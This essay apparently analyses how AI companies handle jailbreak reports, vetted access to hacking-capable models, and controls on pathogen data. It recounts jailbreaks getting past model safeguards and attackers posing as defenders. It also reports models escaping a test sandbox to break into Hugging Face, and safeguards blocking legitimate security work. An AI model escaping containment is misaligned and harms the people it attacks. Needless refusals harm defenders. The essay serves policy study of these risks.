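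Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure. The government had intervened over Fable 5's cyber capabilities, and Anthropic needed to show that it handled such reports well. That is plausible, but cybersecurity and biology also differ. A defender who learns that a model can find a particular software flaw can fix it, whereas nobody can fix the human body's vulnerability to a toxin. This is a good reason to keep biology completions secret, but it applies much less to a general description of how the jailbreak worked.

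Anthropic also drafted a scale for judging jailbreaks, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft that Anthropic published has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they could already get. The top score is for output that matches an expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work.
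- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, for somebody who already knows it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique in the first place.

The company adds the scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else did would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

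The draft lets the company raise the calculated level but not lower it. This helps stop a company from playing down bad news, although the company still chooses the four scores used to calculate the level.

The discoverability score creates an odd incentive to publicize jailbreaks. A technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the maximum score if it is already public, so the same jailbreak is rated more severe if its finder makes it public. That makes sense for deciding how quickly to respond, since more attackers can use a public technique. But it is a poor way to measure how badly the safeguards failed or how much the finder deserves to be paid. A public record of jailbreaks would be easier to interpret if it gave the four scores separately.

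### The case for secrecy

Companies have reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, since anyone who learns it before the fix can use it. They also need to protect their test questions, partly because future participants could tune their prompts to a leaked set. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs under NDA but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers.

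Their compromise would give attackers little. Learning that somebody broke a model's biology safeguards in May, and that the company fixed the problem in June, does not help anyone reproduce the attack, but it would help a government decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

Too much secrecy could also put jailbreaks into the wrong hands. Anthropic itself has argued that people who find jailbreaks may sell them on a black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers already publish on the social network X rather than sign an NDA. They also cite comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that criticize OpenAI's terms. One commenter was interested in the work but thought the NDA was "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away, but the companies could find out by asking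 people who start an application and don't finish it.

Google leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty programme for a different reason. In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a bounty for flaws in Google's AI products. According to SecurityWeek, the company said it did not think a reward programme was "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work by people from several disciplines, whereas a bounty suits a specific bug that an engineer can repair.

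Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's work on Fable 5 supports them. In a little over two weeks, the company trained a classifier that blocked one reported technique more than 99% of the time. But the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Google is right that individual reports will not solve the general problem, so developers should also do the long-term work, but this doesn't justify making reports hard to send.

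Google asks people to report harmful content through its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they found a thumbs-down button with a few labels and a form for unlawful content. Both are meant for complaints about a particular reply. Neither let them explain a method that would produce hundreds of such replies, and neither guaranteed a response.

### Getting one report to several companies

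Developers can pass jailbreaks to each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members. This could get around the NDA problem, since the company that received the report can share it even if the researcher can't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. For now, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member has no way to know whether the others have been warned, and developers outside the Forum have to hear about it some other way.

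FLARE-AI, released as a demonstration in July 2026, lets the researcher choose who receives a report. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) trace it to their group's earlier call for legal protection. They write that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations can take a day or more of filling in forms.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts for the accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI*. Only three of the 12 systems let reporters remain anonymous, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

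FLARE-AI has six fields for everyone to fill in and shows up to 30, depending on the kind of flaw. It turns the answers into a standard report that software can read, and suggests which developers, databases and security bodies should get it. Reporters can remain anonymous and can download the report and send it on themselves, so a researcher doesn't need an employer to use it.

One possible recipient is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. Its staff review reports from FLARE-AI and arrange disclosure with the affected companies when they think it is warranted, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue public notices about a flaw. It is harder for a company to suppress a report that goes through CERT/CC than one sent only to the company.

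At launch, however, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organizations. A developer can also receive a report and do nothing. Every extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak, so it would be safer to send some recipients a summary without the prompt.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and set up an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports year-round and grade them against a common public standard. It would warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then give the developers a limited period to fix the problem. After that, it would help the finder publish, pay a reward funded by the developers, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

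With a clearinghouse, companies would no longer grade reports about their own models, as they do in the private programmes, and a finder would not have to choose between getting paid and warning a second developer. People who submit reports would go through identity checks and sign narrower NDAs, but would not need to have an employer. But the plan depends on companies agreeing to join and pay, which gives them influence over an organization meant to be independent of them. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for models from every participating developer, making it a more attractive target for thieves than any one company's inbox.

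## Vetted access to AI models with fewer cyber safeguards

Some AI companies lower their models' cyber safeguards for people they have vetted, so a security professional who wants a model to write an attack does not always need a jailbreak. OpenAI began doing this in February 2026 through Trusted Access for Cyber, which is probably the largest attempt so far to vet individuals for a dangerous AI capability. Approved users access the model on OpenAI's servers, so the company can monitor what they do and revoke their access, which Meta could not do after it distributed LLaMA.

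Models struggle to tell defenders from attackers because both ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer about to fix the code or from someone planning to break in. According to the trade publication teiss, attackers in recent break-ins tricked models by presenting their requests as legitimate defence work. A company that wants to help only defenders needs evidence from outside the conversation.

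### Differential access

Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had proposed such schemes in June 2025. *Asymmetry by Design* argued for "differential access", or shaping who gets AI hacking tools so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It described three increasingly strict approaches. Developers would spread low-risk tools widely (Promote Access), put conditions on riskier ones (Manage Access), and withhold the most dangerous capabilities from nearly everyone (Deny by Default). They would choose an approach based on what the model can do and on the defender's role and skill.

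Ee and colleagues wanted some defenders to have access even under the strictest approach. They expected attackers to get similar capabilities eventually, so defenders needed time to prepare. The value of a head start therefore depends on how long it lasts and what defenders do with it. A hospital whose supplier finds a flaw three months early gains little if installing the fix takes six months.

### From an identity check to Daybreak

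OpenAI's February pilot relied on an automated identity check. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only level. The company also offered $10 million in credits, aimed at teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Approved users still had to follow OpenAI's rules against stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission.

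On 14 April OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model designed to refuse less security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that it went first to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes how OpenAI also added levels of verification, so that people already in the programme could get more access by giving further evidence that they were defenders. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participating organizations, which ranged from open-source security teams to large enterprises.

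On 30 April OpenAI said it would release its next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a narrower group of "critical cyber defenders", who had to submit credentials and describe what they planned to do. AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticized Anthropic for placing similar restrictions on its own hacking model.

In June OpenAI started letting approved security vendors build a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced safeguards into products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This helps organizations that would never pass a review themselves or think of applying, such as a small clinic that can buy protection from a vetted vendor. The arrangement does much less for an independent researcher, who wants to work with the model directly.

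OpenAI reorganized the programme on 10 August into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorized attacks and advanced research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) described both as open to approved individuals and organizations. By late November, only businesses could apply for Red, though some individuals might have access as an exception.

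### What applicants show and what they get

The table follows the rules that OpenAI published in November 2026.

| Access | What the applicant must show | What they receive | How OpenAI controls use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Nothing about security work | General models with standard safeguards | Automated monitoring |
| Blue, individual | Identity, age of at least 18, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Monitoring; the user turns reduced refusals on when needed |
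| Blue, organization | An application from an administrator; OpenAI may ask about the organization's skills and planned work | The same models as individuals | Monitoring; the administrator chooses which staff and projects get access |
| Red | A separate approval with stronger verification; businesses only | Fewer refusals on the newest general models too, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | As for Blue organizations, with stricter access controls |
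| GPT-6 Cyber | Red approval, a further approval for this model and a verified security setup | GPT-6 Cyber | For software connections, also a list of permitted network addresses |

The physical key is a small device that the user needs to sign in. A thief can abuse a university email account with just a stolen password, but here would also need the key. However, honest users can be locked out too, because individual applicants must give up password sign-in and the usual email recovery. OpenAI warns that someone who loses all their keys may never get the account back.

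Passing the identity check does not guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A well-known vendor can easily show this ability, but a student who has found two serious bugs may not know what to write, and the rules do not specify how much evidence is enough.

After admitting users, OpenAI monitors what they send for suspicious activity. If that activity passes a set threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke their access to the models, according to its guide for developers. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Software can flag a request to attack a bank, but it will often have trouble determining whether the bank agreed to the test, so OpenAI also relies on users' legal attestations.

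In its August announcement, OpenAI reports how often its models comply with hacking requests, but not how many approved users it has caught misusing them. Its access rules do not include the number of people it has admitted or refused. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out how many honest applicants the vetting turns away for each attacker it stops.

### How much Blue access is worth

OpenAI tested how often its models answer advanced hacking requests, such as how to bypass a login or chain several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, answered 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, answered 95.0%. The previous cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, answered 57.3%, and researchers had complained that it kept refusing.

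Blue access added half a percentage point on these requests. OpenAI chose the requests to represent the most sensitive work, and Blue users get more help with ordinary defence, such as analysing malware or checking a patch. Blue access removes the filters that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model is also trained to refuse, and only Red users get a model with different training.

Users with Blue access still have a powerful tool. OpenAI ran its models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit (code that uses a flaw to attack). Under the standard limit of 300 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-5.6-Cyber's main advantage may therefore be that it refuses fewer requests, although it beat Sol on some other tests.

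Access to these models also helps defenders. OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, which an attacker could have combined to corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective barriers. They reported the flaws to Google, which issued a fix. They also found that the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system had more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker extra privileges. An attacker with the same access could have found some of these flaws and kept them secret.

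OpenAI's vetted access has become less useful to independent researchers as its models have improved. Blue gives an individual fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6 Astra or any of the GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models in OpenAI's list. A Blue user who works inside an organization with Red approval can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra, so two people with the same skills and the same Blue approval can get different help from the same model because of where they work. The programme began as an identity check, but its top level of access now also requires affiliation with an approved organization.

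OpenAI had a reason to become stricter. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its scale, and the company held back Astra's strongest hacking features at release. Ee and colleagues had also called for tighter access as capabilities became more dangerous. But the model's danger does not explain why every approved user must belong to a business. OpenAI could have asked individuals for stronger evidence, such as references or a record of responsible bug reports.

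### Anthropic's short list

Anthropic started with institutions, giving around 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026 through a scheme called Project Glasswing. In June it began adding roughly 150 more (CSO Online, 2026). The total of about 200 is small compared with the number of organizations that write or run important software.

Anthropic offers everyone else models with stronger safeguards. teiss reports that Claude Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model. People who need more help can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

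In November, a software engineer described that option in a furious blog post, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). While hackers were tampering with refrigerators in Estonia, the engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product they were working on. It found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To get an exemption from the safeguards, the engineer would have had to send an identity document, wait several business days and give up any exemption from Anthropic's data retention, and Anthropic could still have refused.

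This is one angry person's account, but some of the objections are hard to dismiss. Sending a passport and waiting several days is a lot to ask of somebody who wants to check their own code for an afternoon. Anthropic needs its data retention rule because users' conduct is often the best evidence of their intent, but the retained records may include a company's private code and a list of its unfixed flaws. An engineer whose employer forbids storing such material outside the company may be unable to apply. OpenAI does not promise zero retention to approved users either.

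### Broad access or a short list

OpenAI has argued that security depends on too many people for a company to give access to only a chosen few. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in this field, according to Axios. The software that banks and hospitals run includes code from volunteers, and attackers can enter through its weakest part. An access list of large institutions will leave out many of the people who maintain that code.

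The argument for approving only a few users is that each additional user might misuse the model or have their account stolen. A company with 50 partners can know each one and call that partner's head of security when something looks wrong. With thousands of individual users, it has to rely on software to spot trouble and a support desk to resolve mistakes.

Even if OpenAI approves only a few institutions, many people could get access, because each company's administrator chooses which employees to include. A large bank could enrol hundreds, and OpenAI would rely on the bank to know them. That is reasonable if the bank screens its staff well and would discipline anyone who misused the model. It is less clear that a new hire at the bank deserves more trust than an experienced independent researcher.

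Hosted access also weakens the case for exclusivity. A dishonest Daybreak user cannot leak the model, as somebody did with LLaMA, so if OpenAI notices misuse quickly, it can take more chances on individuals than Meta could.

Both companies have gone beyond their original approach. OpenAI reportedly offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to nine large British banks, and in September it offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to help protect civilian infrastructure. Anthropic added its verification programme for people outside Glasswing. In December the main difference was that OpenAI offered individuals a middle tier with published rules, though it still reserved its most permissive models for institutions.

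### Researchers who lost their access

Around 19 August, several approved users found that OpenAI had removed their access without warning. One of them wrote on the company's forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), that they had used the programme for more than a month when the models disappeared from their account. Customer support said a technical problem had affected a limited number of users, and told them to apply again.

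After a new check, OpenAI's system told a previously approved user that it could not verify their identity or that their account was ineligible. Support then said it could not reset the check, restore the earlier approval or change the new result, which it called "definitive". A second user reported the same refusal. A third exchanged more than 20 messages with OpenAI's AI support without getting access or an explanation.

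Five researchers told TechCrunch they had lost access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, a summary for investors. OpenAI told one of them that "this was an issue on our end" and asked those affected to verify their identity again. OpenAI had paused some model training the same week over security worries, but SentiSense found no evidence that the two were connected.

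A technical fault could plausibly explain why several people lost access at once, but not why people who had passed the check before then failed it. OpenAI may have tightened its criteria, or the second check may have been faulty too. In another forum post, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user says they left the programme because their paid subscription had lapsed, then got the same refusal after resubscribing.

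People post on support forums mostly when they have problems, so we can't tell from these complaints how common such failures are. But they do point to a fault in the appeal process. The refusal message tells people to contact support if they think the refusal is a mistake, but support told at least one user that it had no power to correct it. An independent researcher has no administrator or account manager to take up the case. OpenAI could fix much of this by giving a trained reviewer authority to overrule the automated check.

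### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the datasets described earlier. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI, they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software that connected the environment to the outside. Vetting would not have prevented the break-in, because no dishonest applicant was involved.

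Hugging Face's security staff first tried to investigate the attack with a leading American model, but its safeguards blocked them. Fortune (2026) reported that they then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to detect the attack and understand how far it had gone. Hugging Face said the American models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". OpenAI later added Hugging Face to Trusted Access.

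Companies under attack cannot wait several business days for a reviewer, so vetted access helps them in a crisis only if they applied beforehand. Larger security teams can do that, but smaller ones may not know they need to until a model refuses to help them.

Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wrote on X that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need powerful models without restrictions, especially open models. His company's business is built around open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders were also seeing high refusal rates from the leading models by August. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls the disadvantage caused by such refusals a "safety penalty" and advises organizations to track how often their models refuse.

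### Whether attackers need these models

According to the substitution argument, vetting stops little misuse because attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download. WWT, a technology services company, makes this argument in *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a post published after the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers have stripped the safeguards from mainstream open-weight models in minutes, and a person running such a model at home never encounters OpenAI's filters. WWT concludes that blanket refusals stop few determined attackers but reliably obstruct defenders.

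The argument became stronger during 2026. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, two security companies found that it matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In August its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That month, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

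To limit the danger, Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, and delayed releasing the weights by about two weeks for a safety review. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that the previous GLM model, the strongest open model it had tested for hacking, was roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models, and the gap was shrinking.

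Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that developers cannot instead build models that are unable to hack, because a model that can review code for flaws can also find flaws to attack, just as doctors who learn to treat poisoning also learn how to poison. The essay also considers having models report malicious prompts to the authorities. Large companies could do that, but models running on people's own computers would not, so it might gain only "a few months at best".

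A delay of a few months can still matter if defenders use it to fix flaws. Astra's most advanced hacking features are worth restricting if no open model can match them, because an attacker who fails the check cannot get the same help elsewhere. The benefit of restricting them shrinks as open models improve, so a sensible scheme would relax its rules for each model over time.

OpenAI does this only in part. In November, an individual still needed an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware key to get fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, although GLM-5.2 had rivalled that model in June. An attacker or an honest researcher could instead download GLM-5.2, remove its safeguards and work without OpenAI or anyone else monitoring them.

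## Pathogen research: the 2012 bird flu papers and the new tiers of data access

Biologists were arguing about who should see dangerous results long before AI companies started vetting security researchers. In 2011 two teams found genetic changes that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. US officials wanted the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods, which would go only to people who needed them. Nobody found a workable way to choose those people, and by the end of June 2012 the journals had published both papers with their methods.

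### The bird flu papers

H5N1 rarely infects people, but it kills many of those it does infect. By February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all known patients caught it from poultry. Before the ferret experiments, scientists did not know whether the virus could ever spread easily between mammals, so governments did not know how much to spend preparing for it.

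Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison led the other. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both but did not realize how sensitive the results were until Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the papers.

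The board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The NIH announced the recommendation on 20 December 2011, in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The journals did not have to comply. In January the board's members wrote that their recommendation was unanimous and unprecedented in the life sciences. They feared that a person, organization or government would use the details to make a similar virus.

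In the same December statement, the NIH said the government was working on a way to give the details to people "with a legitimate need". Some scientists clearly had one, because laboratories must know which mutations matter to look for them in viruses from wild birds and farms, and they couldn't learn this from the conclusions alone. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012) reproduces a passage in which the researchers argued that finding such mutations should trigger more aggressive efforts to control the virus.

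### Why nobody could choose the recipients

The WHO invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to discuss the two bird flu papers. The group included people directly involved in the work and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both papers in full under tight security. The WHO could control access at a single meeting, but the participants had to decide whether anyone could control it for laboratories around the world.

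They asked what an applicant would have to show, which organization would decide, how it would send the details securely, and whether recipients would keep them confidential. According to the meeting's report, also in the National Academies volume, no practical system existed, and the participants did not think anyone could set one up quickly. The main difficulty was that the people who needed the details were spread across many countries and kinds of organization, so sharing the details securely with all of them would have been hard.

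Restricting the results also faced legal obstacles. In 2011 the WHO's member states had adopted an agreement that links the sharing of flu virus samples to the sharing of benefits from research on them. The Congressional Research Service explains that a country that had supplied samples might see restricted results as a breach of that agreement and stop sending more. US export rules exempt research that scientists share openly, but a government security review before publication can remove the exemption, so sending the details to a foreign laboratory could have required a licence.

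Some participants also doubted that redaction would hide much. Both teams had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably have worked out what was missing. That is a good argument against relying on redaction to stop a state weapons programme. The argument is weaker when the attackers are less skilled, because they might manage to follow a published method they could not have developed themselves.

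The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because public health laboratories needed the information urgently. However, CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* reports that two participants did not support publishing the papers in full: Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded the research.

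### The board changes its advice

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarification.

The majority no longer thought the papers would help anyone do harm soon. They judged that neither team had described a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They had also seen unpublished data on how H5N1 was changing in nature, which made the mutations look more useful for surveillance. And they worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding information they needed.

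The six dissenters read Fouchier's revised paper and concluded that his modified viruses appeared to be as dangerous as the strain they came from. They also doubted that surveillance laboratories could use the findings in time, because the system was poorly equipped to spot a new strain before it spread. A third of the experts therefore disagreed with the rest about how hazardous the paper was, even though all of them had the same documents and the same classified briefing. A gatekeeper classifying such work alone will sometimes get it wrong.

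The second review came about partly because no one had found a way to choose recipients, but the board did not reject the idea of restricted access. Members on both sides said a way to share sensitive findings with selected people was critically needed. Michael Osterholm, a board member, accused the NIH of "kicking the can down the road". The NIH replied that it was still working on a secure system, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*.

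In April the US health secretary and the NIH's director accepted the board's new advice, as Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. The papers came out in May and June, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment of the risks, which favoured full publication. Its editors then said they would not consider removing key details from any future paper or limiting those details to selected readers.

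The US government also started looking for dangerous projects earlier in the research process. A policy issued in March 2012 required agencies to review the research they funded on certain pathogens and toxins, and to agree on precautions with the researchers. The NIH found 785 projects that used the listed agents and judged that 10 raised serious concerns, seven of which involved flu. An agency that identifies a risky project early has time to decide who will see the results, as the NIH did not in late 2011.

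### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed his own government's permission. According to van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, the American debate surprised Dutch officials, who thought an export licence was the only tool they had. European Union export rules cover both goods and knowledge that could have military uses, and the government decided that these rules applied to sending the manuscript to *Science*.

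At first Fouchier refused to apply for an export licence. "We are convinced we do not need one," he said, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He later applied under protest. Publishing without a licence might have brought him up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The trade minister, Henk Bleker, granted the licence in late April 2012, as CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported.

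Erasmus Medical Center went to court to challenge the licence requirement. On 20 September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling because Fouchier already had his licence, so the courts never settled whether a scientist needs one to publish. Arms Control Law dates the appeal ruling to 15 July and van der Bruggen to 22 June. Afterwards the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the ruling left the export control system in place.

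This kind of licence could not have settled the problem that the WHO meeting failed to solve. Once the minister let *Science* have the paper for publication, anyone could read it. If he had refused, no one would have received the details, including public health laboratories.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

In 2012 officials worried that an attacker would read the papers and repeat the experiments. Today they also have to worry that someone will train an AI model on the data. Biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Some can predict how a mutation will affect a virus, which helps vaccine designers and could also help weapon designers.

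*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The table lists the access control and some of the safeguards the paper suggests for each level.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access control | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is most biology | Optional monitoring | None required |
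| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, a record of the user's purpose |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Identity accreditation | The same, plus hardware keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
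| BDL-3 | Spread, severity, immune evasion and resistance to treatment in virus families likely to infect people | Use approval | The same, plus a secured research environment and checks on how the user types |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Pre-screening | The same, plus facial recognition |

A genetic sequence alone falls into a lower level than the same sequence with notes on what each mutation does. Researchers have to measure those effects in experiments, which take money and skill. Computing power and code are much easier to obtain, so Bloomfield and colleagues think controlling the data may be one of the most effective ways to limit dangerous models. An attacker denied a jailbreak collection can write new jailbreaks at home, but cannot easily measure how hundreds of mutations change a virus.

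The restrictions would apply only to newly created data. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, argues that trying to remove data that is already public would probably fail and could harm the public health systems that depend on it. She also argues that most of the data needed for future biological models does not exist yet. If she is right, governments can still control much of the important data, but the restrictions would come too late if existing data turns out to be enough for those models.

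After a 2025 conference, more than 100 researchers endorsed a broad call for data controls to stop people using AI to make biological weapons. They did not endorse these five levels, so Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* overstated the framework's support when it reported that they had endorsed it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a *Science* article by many of the same people, also refers to that call.

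The proposal does not explain in detail what "identity accreditation" or "use approval" would require, so how an independent researcher would fare is unclear. Identity checks need not involve an employer. But for the secured environments meant for the top two levels, Bloomfield and colleagues describe access agreements that approve institutions as well as researchers. An independent researcher could be locked out of those environments unless some other body were allowed to vouch for them.

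Some of the safeguards also need more work. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden mark in a dataset is difficult to preserve once people edit the data or use it in a laboratory. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour, such as a burst of downloads in the week before someone leaves a job, will produce false alarms until its operators know what normal use looks like.

### Evidence from models trained without viruses

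Two developers have already tried leaving viruses out of their models' training data. ESM3 generates proteins, and its developers excluded viral proteins. It then did noticeably worse on tests related to viruses. The team behind Evo 2, which models whole genomes, left out viruses that infect organisms with complex cells. Evo 2 performed poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people.

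Other people can partly undo this kind of exclusion. Evo 2's weights are public, and several members of the BDL team fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on the missing sequences from viruses that infect humans. The fine-tuned model was better than the original at predicting viral sequences that neither round of training had included. It was also better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

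These results show that a developer cannot rely on leaving data out of training when anyone can download it and fine-tune the model on it. They do not show that the fine-tuned model could make a weapon, because designing a working virus takes much more than predicting sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that somebody has to control the data itself. They add that this could make it safer to release models openly, because outsiders would have less access to dangerous data for fine-tuning.

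But these experiments provide only indirect support for the proposed levels. They involved viral sequences, which the framework places near the bottom and which are already public in large collections. The strictest controls would apply to experimental data on what mutations do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming such data matters most. They also note that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn enough from sequences.

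The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is more sceptical, saying that nobody can identify in advance which data points to remove so that a model loses a dangerous ability but keeps its useful ones. The main alternative is to exclude large amounts of data, which would hold back research. This problem is serious for developers who leave data out of training altogether, but less serious for managed access, since approved scientists could still train models on the restricted data. A gatekeeper would still have to decide where the restricted category ends.

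### A board, deadlines and appeals

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules that name the virus families, kinds of experiment and amounts of data covered. They want the rules to leave little room for judgement. US policy has asked scientists whether they could "reasonably" anticipate that an experiment would produce a more infectious pathogen, and careful people can disagree about that, as the NSABB's members did in 2012.

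A scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool supplied by the board. An institutional or regional committee would then check the classification, and the board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. This way, a researcher would know the restrictions before starting, whereas Fouchier learned about his after finishing the experiments and writing the paper.

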